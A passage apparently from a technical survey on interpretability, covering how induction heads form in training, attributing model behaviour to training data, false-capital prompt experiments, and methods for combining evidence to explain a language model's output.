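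The paper reports no new experiments, but it states that its position would be refuted if selection rules derived from attribution did no better on new text than filters that need less compute, with total compute held equal. This is a sensible test for choosing data but a poor one for explaining an output, because a keyword filter might select equally good training text without showing where a model learned its answer.

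Someone explaining an output mostly needs the first two claims in the table. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by Coalson and colleagues that shows how easy it is to get the second claim wrong. Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the documents that made a small model produce toxic text. Deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

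The document scores had mixed common function words and isolated unusual tokens in harmless text with passages that were toxic. When Coalson and colleagues instead scored individual tokens, subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, and, during training, penalised the dense clusters that remained, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The token scores from the small model also worked for models with up to 1 billion parameters. But all of these models trained on the same text, so it is unknown whether the pattern would identify harmful passages in another corpus.

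## How training produces attention heads

Suppose an attention map shows that a head at the second "Marta" in a news report gives nearly all its weight to "Kowalska". Contribution measures and ablations can establish what the head did with that word, but not why the model has a head that attends this way. The architecture is part of the reason, because it limits the kinds of head a model can form, and training is the rest. Researchers understand the role of training best for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

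### From A B ... A to B

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism as two heads in different layers. If "Marta" (A) and "Kowalska" (B) are each treated as a single token, the news report contains A B, then other words, then A again.

1. At "Kowalska", a head in an earlier layer gives most of its weight to the token just before it and adds information about "Marta" to the residual stream. This head does the same at every position, whatever the words are, and is known as a previous-token head.
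2. At the second "Marta", the induction head computes a query from "Marta". Its key at each position reflects what the previous-token head copied there, so the key at "Kowalska" matches the query.
3. The induction head gives most of its weight to "Kowalska" and copies information about that token, which raises the score of "Kowalska" as the next token.

The heatmap shows a bright cell linking "Marta" to "Kowalska", but the head found "Kowalska" by matching the earlier "Marta" just before it, whose own cell may be dark. If "Marta" had not occurred earlier, the head would have attended to the first token as a sink.

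An induction head could also be active in the Polish prompt. If the model begins its answer with "The capital of Poland is", a head at "is" can attend to "London", which followed "is" in the first sentence. But the question also contains "is", followed by "the", so a head that matches only one token could attend to either "London" or "the". Elhage and colleagues found that some small models also develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that induction heads can match longer sequences such as "Poland is".

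The rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is no help, and the heads still attended to the right tokens. Olsson and colleagues then made this behaviour the definition of an induction head. A common measure, the prefix-matching score, uses $n$ random tokens followed by the same $n$ tokens again. With $a_{ij}$ for the weight that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$, the score is

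$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

A head's induction score is its average attention weight on the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. A perfect induction head would score 1.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a model with a single attention layer, a head computes every key from a token's starting vector, which contains nothing about the neighbouring words. The score between "Marta" and "Kowalska" would therefore be the same if the word before "Kowalska" were "Anna". Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model without feed-forward layers can learn which words tend to follow each other, and rules of the form "if A came up earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". Such a model can copy crudely. In one of theirs, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of tokens they attended to, but the model had to learn in training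 which tokens could plausibly come next.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites an exception to the two-layer requirement, in which Sanford and colleagues found that one layer was enough, but only if the size of the model's vectors grew exponentially. Models with several layers that add position codes to their starting vectors, as GPT-2 does, can also build an induction head with a second algorithm, which does arithmetic on positions.

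A second layer makes induction heads possible but does not guarantee them. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads did not combine with heads in the other layer to any important extent.

### What the data have to contain

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They found that in every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly and early, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

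Aoyama and colleagues found that this point depends on how much text the model processes between updates to its parameters. If each update uses $B$ texts of $C$ tokens, induction heads start to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

updates. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 such texts, it is about 780 updates but 407 million tokens, so larger batches lead to fewer updates but more text. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, which flatters the formula somewhat because both numbers contain $B$ and $C$ as factors. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

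Whether induction heads form depends on repetition. Models trained with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer had no induction heads after a billion tokens of training. None formed either when Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at its normal length but selected the data so that only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated word pair.

They then trained 60 small models on text generated from real word-pair statistics, varying frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of positions at which the first word of an earlier pair comes up again, and reliability is how often the second word then follows. Repeated pairs occur at 9% of positions whether frequency is 0.1 and reliability is 0.9 or the reverse. Induction heads formed in the first case but not in the second, where copying the earlier continuation would usually be wrong.

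Repetition alone was not enough either. In artificial text where each word was independent of the one before, the prefix-matching score stayed low even at the highest rates of repetition, although other measures showed some induction-like behaviour.

Aoyama and colleagues also summarise a 2022 study of image labelling by Chan, Santoro and colleagues, which linked learning from context to "bursty" data. Data is bursty when similar items come in clusters. Ordinary text is bursty, since a report that mentions Marta Kowalska once will probably mention her again. Bursty data made the models rely more on the examples in their input and less on what they had memorised. When a few labels were very common and most were rare, as with words in a language, the models were good at both learning from context and using what they had memorised.

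### Tracing one head to training samples

These experiments identify properties of the data as a whole. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces a head to particular training samples with a modified influence function. The function estimates how samples affect the head's behaviour instead of an output, and it includes only the head's own parameters.

For an induction head, the measure is how much the head directly raises the score of the correct next token on repeated random sequences, and the calculation includes all four of the head's matrices. For a previous-token head, the measure is its average weight on the previous token, and the calculation includes only the query and key matrices. A high score for a training sample means that more training on it should strengthen the head. Restricting the calculation to one head reduces computation but misses indirect effects.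 A sample might help an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it depends on, and the score would not count this.

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest Pythia models with the original settings and data order. They scored every sample from the period in which the head forms, because scoring the entire training corpus would have taken too much computation. In some runs, they prevented the model from learning from the highest-scoring samples, and in others they inserted extra copies of those samples. The table gives the set-up for induction heads.

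| Model | Training steps covered | Samples scored | Samples repeated | Samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Pythia 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

The changes therefore affected about 10% of the samples in that period (12% for the repeated samples in the largest model) and a much smaller share of the whole corpus. The periods end earlier for larger models, so size may matter more than Aoyama and colleagues found, at least below 50 million parameters, the smallest size they tested. In all four models, the previous-token head that Chen and colleagues studied is in the layer directly before the induction head, as expected from the two-step mechanism.

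Removing the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. These results held for both types of head.

High-scoring samples might simply be repetitive, so Chen and colleagues also ran a stricter control for the induction head. They inserted samples that matched the selected ones in two- and three-token sequences, unpredictability and type of source. The selected samples still had a stronger effect, so the scores reflect more than short repeats. Samples were also less effective when the researchers chose them using a version of the score that measured only where the head attended, not what it copied.

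Many of the top samples for induction heads were highly repetitive LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, or XML, a markup format for data. One was a file of colour settings that repeats nearly the same long code under each colour. Others were program code, database rows and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg". Such text helps to build a head that the model later uses on ordinary prose, though a developer might well filter it out as noise.

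The structure of these samples seems to matter more than their content. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 samples for the 14M model and write programs that generate new text from those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16% compared with ordinary training. The 160M model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with patterns from the 14M model's samples, but only to 0.521 with patterns from its own top samples. The models they checked did not get noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text or recalling facts.

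### Influential samples are not indispensable

The high-scoring samples mainly affected how soon the induction head formed. Runs with these samples removed and runs with them repeated eventually reached similar scores. The head also kept growing when Chen and colleagues randomly excluded 95% of the samples in the period from training. Their interpretation that the removal experiments show the high-scoring samples are necessary for the head is therefore too strong.

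The high-scoring samples were spread evenly over the period rather than concentrated just before the head appeared. When Chen and colleagues moved samples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000 to steps 1,400–1,500, all three sets beat random samples. They conclude that support for the head accumulates across the whole corpus until the head forms, with high-scoring samples contributing more per sample. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

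The model would still form an induction head if any small set of documents were removed from its training data. Similarly, many documents can substitute for one another in teaching a model a well-known fact.

The evidence is also stronger for induction heads in general than for any one of them. In the 14M model, samples selected for one induction head also strengthened the others, and influenced them about ten times as much as they influenced other kinds of head. In the 160M model, the changes to the data strengthened some heads and weakened others. One head's induction score fell by 0.26, so someone who had measured only that head could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the mechanism.

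There is no retraining evidence for larger models. Chen and colleagues scored samples for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours, compared with 11.6 for the smallest Pythia. The top samples included alphabetical word lists, a table of months and values, and a list of television episodes. These are plausible sources for an induction head, but plausibility is weak evidence here, just as it is when a heatmap highlights sensible words.

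### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part better. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of it, including looser forms of copying, such as translating a sentence by finding similar words earlier in the text. In-context learning improved sharply in the same short period of training when the heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward layers, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

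Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning in their retrained models as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token and the first 50. In-context learning improved when they repeated the high-scoring samples and got worse when they removed them, and the induction heads changed in the same direction.

They call this direct causal evidence, but training data affect the whole model. Repetitive text could improve in-context learning through other components while also building induction heads, and Chen and colleagues accept that hidden confounders remain possible. They also cite a more specific test, a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova that ablated the heads in a finished model and found that it became worse at learning from examples in the prompt. But Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes this kind of learning to a different set of heads. The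 evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning is good, but how much they contribute in large models is still disputed.

### Another run or another checkpoint

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of batch and context size, using three random starting points for each, and found that the starting point had little effect on when induction heads formed.

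The components that carry out a mechanism seem to be less stable than the mechanism itself. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on this from earlier studies. Tigges and colleagues found that high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, but the neurons involved changed considerably. Rivière and Trott found that the heads most responsible for distinguishing the senses of a word were in different layers in different runs. The learned features used in attribution graphs can also differ when researchers retrain the feature-finding network from a different starting point.

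A statement such as "head 10 in layer 5 is the induction head" is about one set of parameters. The training data can explain why Pythia 160M has induction heads, but the random starting parameters may be the reason that this head became one instead of its neighbour.

An explanation can also go out of date as training continues. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a model relies less on induction heads for a task once it has memorised the task in its parameters. Two checkpoints could therefore give the same answer to the same prompt for different reasons, so a developer who updates a model should repeat the tests.

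### Does an explanation need the model's history?

Biderman and colleagues argue that explaining why a finished model gave an output is useful but "fundamentally limited" as science. They would ask why the model developed the behaviour. An explanation of one set of parameters may not apply to any other. Explaining the training process can account for every model the process produces, and could also let developers predict a behaviour before training ends and change the data before the behaviour sets in.

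Examining only a finished model can be misleading. Some networks contain neurons that respond to a single category, and researchers once thought these neurons were a promising way to understand the network. Later work found that the neurons harmed performance, and a 2023 study explained that this was because they were left over from early training. Researchers can also test what a mechanism does by changing the course of training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), they changed when a model developed an internal representation of syntax and confirmed that its grammatical abilities depended on that step.

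Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining single outputs has practical value, for instance to companies checking a product or showing that they comply with rules. They also accept that fixes applied after training are often necessary, but consider many of them brittle. For example, safety training can fail when a user phrases a harmful request in the past tense.

One argument for explaining a finished model without its training history is that its parameters and the prompt together determine the probabilities of every possible next token. Two models with identical parameters would compute every answer in the same way, even if their training had differed. Researchers can therefore study the finished model to find out which inputs and components mattered, and check their answers with experiments. Elhage and colleagues used a trained model's parameters to work out how its induction heads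 operate and confirmed the account on random tokens, without knowing which documents had produced the heads. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", also without reference to training. The brittleness of many safety fixes is a weak objection to this argument, because a developer can apply such a fix without explaining anything about the model's internals.

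I find this case convincing for the narrow question of what produced one output.

It does not extend to claims about other models or about why the model learned what it did. Biderman and colleagues are right that those claims require studying training.

In practice, researchers often cannot observe attention heads forming during training. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available model family with checkpoints early enough to show induction heads forming. The first checkpoint of the original OLMo models comes after about 4 billion tokens, by which time the heads have probably already formed.

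## Combining the evidence into one explanation

Someone explaining an output may have a heatmap, an ablation result, an attention head that changes the answer and a few matching training documents. They can easily arrange these findings into a story afterwards. The following procedure makes that harder by requiring the explainer to decide in advance what each finding could show.

1. State the question as a choice between two outputs, and record the model, prompt and settings. "Why did Pythia-1.4B answer 'London' and not 'Warsaw'?" is better than "Why did it answer 'London'?", because the alternative determines which altered prompt to use and which scores to compare.
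2. Write down rival explanations before looking at an attention map, along with a result that would count against each one.
3. Run the tests on which the rivals predict different results. Start with changes to the prompt, which are quick and show what the later tests have to account for.
4. Report each claim separately, with the test behind it, the models and prompts it covers, and any rival that the tests did not rule out.

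Research on prompts containing false statements shows how leaving out a competing explanation can lead to a mistaken account of a model's output. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of them. The paper treated the right answer, "Apple", as a recalled fact. But *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts the subject's name contains the right answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" contains the name of its maker. A model can answer these prompts correctly by copying from the product's name instead of recalling a fact.

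When Campregher and colleagues strengthened two heads that favour the right answer, GPT-2 gave that answer for 71% of the prompts with such a hint and 23% of those without. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only prompts that the model completes correctly when the false statement is absent. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met this condition.

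### The false-capital experiment

The prompt about Poland and London comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), which paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make about 63,000 prompts. Pythia-1.4B repeated the false capital in 26% of its answers and gave the real one in 43%. These add up to 69%, so the paper's statement that models gave one of the two cities at least 80% of the time does not seem to hold for this model.

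Pythia's training corpus is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how many of its 210 million documents mention each place. Models gave the real capital more often when the corpus mentioned the country more often. They repeated the false capital less often when that city was well known. For example, they were less likely to repeat Beijing as another country's capital than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, relied more on memorised answers. As model size increased, this preference appeared first for the countries mentioned most often.

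Yu and colleagues then looked for heads that directly favoured one city over the other. They picked a head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B that favoured the real capital and multiplied its value vectors by −0.7. The share of false capitals rose from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%), and the share of real ones fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head worked much less well, raising the share of real capitals only to 50%.

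Multiplying by a negative number makes the head push in the opposite direction, here at 70% of its usual strength, rather than just removing it. The experiment therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it normally decides it. The effect also didn't carry over to CounterFact, a collection of true and false statements on many subjects, where the same interventions made both the true and the false answers less common.

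### What changed in newer models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. Their 31 models included Qwen3 and Ministral 3 as well as the older Pythia and GPT-2 families. How often a country was mentioned had a clear effect in 17 of the models. Pythia-1.4B gave the real capital in 10.8% of prompts about the tenth of countries mentioned least often, and in 67.1% of prompts about the tenth mentioned most often.

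The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts well. They also note that they took frequencies from a general word list, which may not match Qwen's training data. A simpler possibility for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the real capital too rarely for an effect to show, in at most 2.4% of prompts in any frequency group. The version of this model without post-training is a better counterexample, because it gave the real capital in 21 to 32% of prompts in every group, with no upward trend.

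The wording of the question mattered even more. Qwen3-14B preferred the real capital in 0.0% of prompts with the original question, and in 95.0% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the equivalent for another country). Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. Someone who tried only one wording would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how these models handle false statements.

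Post-training had no consistent effect either. On the capitals, the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3 gave the memorised answer 41.4 percentage points more often than the base models, while the reasoning versions gave it 13.8 points less often.

Claims about individual heads have been the least reliable. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured false answers. Switching it off raised the share of right answers only from 15% to 22%, and strengthening two heads that favoured right answers helped about as little. They couldn't tell whether their method had missed the important heads or whether the behaviour depends on many heads.

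An attention head can also have opposite effects on different prompts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed heads from Gemma 2B one at a time. Removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the false capital by 0.13 when the prompt contained one false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph. Two of the four heads with the largest effects reversed in this way.

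The effects of removing heads were also not additive. With the false paragraph, removing the most helpful head raised the probability of the real capital from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

### Explaining one answer

Suppose Pythia-1.4B answers "London" to the Polish prompt. The published results are averages over many countries, so anyone explaining this answer would have to rerun the tests on this prompt. But the averages show which tests can distinguish between the rival explanations.

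A person with only the attention map would probably see late heads attending to "London" and conclude that the model gave this answer because it attended to that word. Ortu and colleagues found that all the highly active heads attended to the false answer, whichever answer they favoured. Some copied it and others lowered its score. Campregher and colleagues repeated one of these experiments, in which they took two heads that lowered the false answer's score and multiplied their attention weight on that answer by five. GPT-2's right answers rose from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000, so more attention to the false answer had made the model less likely to give it. The map would probably show just as much attention to "London" if the model had answered "Warsaw".

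Changing the prompt can rule out several explanations. For example, the model may not have learned the capital of Poland, which the explainer can check by leaving out the false sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had learned 85% or more of the capitals, so this explanation is unlikely here.

The model may instead be repeating any city that appears next to "the capital of Poland", whatever the sentence states. Changing the sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London" tests this. Across all countries, the change reduced the share of prompts in which Pythia-1.4B preferred the false capital from 47% to 27%. The sentence's meaning therefore mattered, but more than half of the preference remained. For the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, the share went from 96% to 97%, so the word "not" did not reduce it. For Pythia-12B, the share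 fell from 51% to 9%. If our model still answers "London" after this change, it can produce that answer without a statement that London is the capital.

Fouilhé and colleagues added about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells to the prompts for Pythia-2.8B. The model preferred the false capital in 92.5% of prompts when this text separated the false sentence from the question, but in only 40.7% when it came before both. The false sentence had more effect when it was further from the question, which makes copying a less convincing explanation. As they note, this is hard to explain with induction heads that simply favour recent text.

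The head in layer 15 seems to explain the output in terms of components, but its effect has two possible interpretations. Suppose it increases the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London" by 2 points. It might add 2 to "Warsaw", which would be recall, or subtract 2 from "London", which would be suppression of copying. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 turns the 2 points into −1.4 in both cases, so the rescaling experiment can't distinguish them. Yu and colleagues also found that the head's output relates to geographical words, but their matrix decomposition doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers the scores of those words for a given prompt.

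The explainer can decide between the readings by first looking at the head's contribution to each score separately. The next step is to put a true statement in the prompt and strengthen the head. If the head recalls facts, this should do no harm. If it suppresses copying, the model should give the right answer less often. Campregher and colleagues ran this second test on heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. With true statements, GPT-2 answered correctly less than 90% of the time when they multiplied the heads' attention to the answer by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. General damage probably doesn't explain these errors, because strengthening random heads by up to ten times had hardly changed GPT-2's answers to the original prompts. The heads they tested appear to suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true, though the head in Pythia-1.4B may work differently.

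Corpus counts make the answer "London" more surprising. Poland and London are both common in text, and both frequency effects that Yu and colleagues found would favour "Warsaw". The counts help explain why "Warsaw" was a likely alternative, but the reason the model answered "London" instead has to come from the prompt and how the model processed it.

Researchers need models that share either training data or architecture and differ in the other to separate the effects of the two. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares Pythia with Mamba models, which have no attention heads but were trained on the same data. When a text contained a true fact that the model didn't otherwise know, the 790-million-parameter Mamba repeated it in all 14 cases and the 2.8-billion-parameter one in 7 out of 8. The samples are small, but they show that a model can retrieve a statement from its prompt without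 attention.

When asked about rare facts without supporting text, the 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba each answered 3 of 200 questions correctly, and both made factual errors on the same 182. This overlap is only weak evidence that the errors come from the training data, because both models did so badly that the comparison could easily have missed a contribution from attention.

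If the tests on our prompt turned out as the averages suggest, the explanation could consist of these claims:

| Claim | Support | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The false sentence led the model to answer "London" | Without it, the model answers "Warsaw" | Which feature of the sentence mattered |
| The model used what the sentence states | With "is not London", it answers "Warsaw" | Whether this holds for other wordings of the question |
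| The head in layer 15 worked against "London" | It lowers the score of "London", and strengthening it also makes a true statement less likely to be repeated | How much the other heads contributed |
| The model had learned the real capital in training | It answers correctly without the false sentence, and the corpus links Poland with Warsaw | Which documents taught it the fact |

### When the evidence disagrees

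Different tests can give conflicting results without any of them being wrong, because they often measure different things.

| Disagreement | Likely reasons | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A word has a high attention weight, but removing it has no effect | The word is an attention sink, its value vector is small, or the prompt repeats the information elsewhere | Measure its contribution, and remove all the repetitions together |
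| Removing a word has an effect, but its attention weight is low | Earlier layers moved its information to another position, one head matters but the average hides it, or the deletion broke the sentence | Replace the word instead of deleting it, then examine heads separately and block the routes through other positions |
| A phrase is frequent in the training data, but the answer changes with the context | Training made one answer available, and the prompt favoured another | Use the count to explain why that answer was a candidate, and use changes to the prompt to explain the choice |
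| A component has a strong effect, but no training text matches the output | The model learned the fact from other wording, the component does something general such as copying, or the intervention was unnatural | Search for paraphrases and other names, test the component on unrelated prompts, and make no claim about a source |

Averaging over prompts causes some of these conflicts. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head in layer 24 whose average effect on the choice between the true and the false answer was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The head favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. A researcher ranking heads by average effect would have ignored this one, even though it may have strongly affected the answer to a single prompt about a capital.

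An intervention can also look more successful than it was if researchers leave some answers out of the count. Dotsinski and colleagues rewrote the prompts for GPT-2 so that a direct question followed the false statement. The right answer had won in only 5% of the original prompts, but after the rewrite the two answers were about equally common. Strengthening two attention heads then raised the share of right answers to 94%, but that share excludes more than 1,300 prompts for which the model now gave neither answer. Across all 4,329 prompts, the model gave the right answer for 2,751, or 64%. An explainer should therefore report how often a change produces a third answer.

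### Do shared techniques mean shared errors?

The position paper *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for scoring inputs, training data and components differ mainly in what they score. Each group includes methods that remove something and measure the effect, methods that use gradients, and methods that fit a simple linear model to the results of many changes. Methods from different groups that use the same technique may therefore fail in the same way.

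Some of their errors are the same. Suppose A and B are two sentences in a prompt, two attention heads or two training documents. In one case, either is enough to produce the answer, and in the other, the model needs both. The table gives the effect of removing A, the effect of adding A when B is absent, and A's Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding A over every possible order. The values for B are the same.

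| Case | Removing A | Adding A alone | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removal on its own makes A look irrelevant in the first case, whether A is a sentence, a head or a document. *Towards Unified Attribution* points out this weakness for inputs and for training data, and presents Shapley values as a remedy because they account for combinations. Shapley values divide the credit sensibly, but they give the same result in both cases, so they can't show whether A was replaceable or indispensable. Removing A and then adding it alone shows the difference and requires far fewer runs, since exact Shapley values need every subset. For training data, each subset means another training run.

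Gradients also have a weakness that would affect all three kinds of attribution. Suppose the score of "London" is 6 points above that of "Warsaw", and a single sentence, head or group of documents accounts for 8 of those points. If we consider only these two answers, "London" has a probability of 0.998. The gradient at that point is so small that we would predict a fall of only 0.02 from removing the 8 points. The actual fall is 0.88, because "Warsaw" is then ahead by 2 points. This error disappears if we measure the difference in scores instead of the probability.

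Other errors depend on what the method changes. Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Removing a head can cause later components to compensate within the same run. An influence function ignores the order of the training data, so it gives two identical documents the same score. TracIn, which adds up gradient products during training, can give them different scores.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when both use the same technique, because they can share some of the same errors. If removing a sentence from the prompt and removing an attention head both have no effect, each may still matter, because other parts of the prompt or model may compensate for the removal. A better second test than another removal would be to add the sentence to a prompt that lacks it, or the head's output to a run that lacks it.

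Disagreement between scoring methods needs similar care. *Towards Unified Attribution* cites a 2022 study showing that eight well-known methods for scoring inputs all fit a simple model to the original one near a given input. The methods differ in which inputs they count as near and in how they measure the fit, so two of them can rank the words of a prompt differently for the same language model.

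### What each level of access allows

Many explainers can't run all these tests, because the developer controls the model and the data.

| Access | Available tests | Strongest claim | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Changing the prompt and counting the answers | This part of the prompt changed how often the model gave the answer | Which components or training documents were responsible |
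| Open weights | Exact probabilities, attention maps, contributions, ablation of components and activation patching | This component affected this answer in this model | Where the model learned it |
| Open weights and training data | Corpus counts, text search and influence estimates as well | These documents contain the fact and probably contributed to the answer | Proof that a document was responsible, unless someone retrains the model or traces the original training run |

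An explainer who can see only the model's answers has to estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. If the model answers "London" about half the time, an estimate of that share from 100 answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point change between two versions of a prompt takes about 800 answers to each, and even then the change is only twice its standard error. Testing every word of a long prompt this way quickly becomes impractical, so it is better to test whole sentences.

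A commercial service may also add instructions or search results that the user can't see, in which case the explainer doesn't know the full input. Results on the underlying model may not apply to the service either. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all their models plain text without the formatting that chat products add, so their figures for Qwen3 don't show how a chatbot based on it would answer.

Someone without access to a model can study a substitute, called a proxy model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers an outsider who has the training data but not the trained model. The outsider trains a proxy on the same data and calculates how much each example influences it. These scores approximated the target model's scores well when both models belonged to the same architecture family, such as transformers, even if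 their sizes differed. They did not approximate them well when the architectures differed, even if the outsider could query the target and train the proxy to imitate its outputs.

Zhang and colleagues also got informative scores from untrained models. This is useful for choosing data with little compute, but it is a problem for explaining a particular model's answer, because an untrained model has learned nothing and its scores must come from the data and the architecture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation measure can't assess how well a method explains one specific set of trained parameters. A proxy is therefore better suited to estimating what models tend to learn from a dataset than to establishing why a company's model produced a certain sentence.

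Proxies are also risky for explaining the role of the prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that models agree only weakly on the effect of deleting single words, so an open model can be a poor guide to which words affected a closed model's output.

None of this works without the training data. Zhang and colleagues assume the outsider has all of it, because otherwise there is nothing to score. An outsider with a single document can at most try to find out whether the developer trained on it, a separate task called membership inference.

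Disclosure rules help only a little. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which Zhang and colleagues cite, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. Such a summary might confirm that a developer used a certain kind of source, but nobody can search it for a phrase or calculate influence scores from it. The requirement can depend on when a model came onto the market, and legislators can amend it, so anyone relying on it should check the current text of the Act. Zhang and colleagues also mention two proposals, from 2023 and 2024, that would require companies to inform government bodies about their data sources, but these would not give outside researchers the text either.

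### When part of an explanation is enough

An explanation only has to support the decision someone wants to make with it. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes utility from faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps a person achieve a goal, such as deciding whether to accept a fact-checking verdict. Sun concludes that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task.

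Checking a summary usually requires only part of an explanation. Suppose a summary states that a company's revenue fell, and a reader wants to know whether the source document supports this. If the reader finds a passage stating that revenue fell, the claim is supported, regardless of which model components produced the summary or whether the model used that passage. An attention map is acceptable for finding candidate passages because the reader checks each one against the claim, so a bad suggestion wastes only a little time. But if none of the highlighted passages supports the claim, the reader still has to search the rest of the document before calling the claim unsupported.

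Finding the passages the model used is harder, especially in a long answer. A model generates each sentence from the prompt and everything it has already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that many methods count only the direct effect of the prompt and ignore the effect of earlier sentences.

Suppose the first sentence of a summary depends 90% on passage A and 10% on passage B. The second sentence depends 20% on A, 20% on B and 60% on the first sentence. A method that counts only direct effects would rate the passages as equally important to the second sentence. Walker and Ewetz also pass on the influence that came through the first sentence:

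| Passage | Direct influence | Through the first sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.26 |

In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this method improved the scores of existing methods on tasks that require several steps, with average gains of up to 40%. The calculation assumes that influence passes along in fixed proportions, much as attention rollout does between layers. It also sets negative influences to zero, so a passage that made the model less likely to write a sentence disappears from the explanation. For a one-word answer such as "London", there are no earlier sentences, so the method gives the same result as the direct method.

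Other decisions also need only part of the evidence. A user who wants to stop a model from repeating a false sentence can delete the sentence and check that the answer changes. An editor who suspects that a model has reproduced a published article can start with a text search, without analyzing attention heads.

A developer who plans to switch off a head so that a model stops repeating false statements needs much more evidence than one explained answer, which can't show how the change will affect other prompts. In Gemma 2B, the same removal had opposite effects on a false sentence and a false paragraph. The developer would have to test the change on false sentences, false paragraphs, and prompts in which the statement is true and the model should repeat it.
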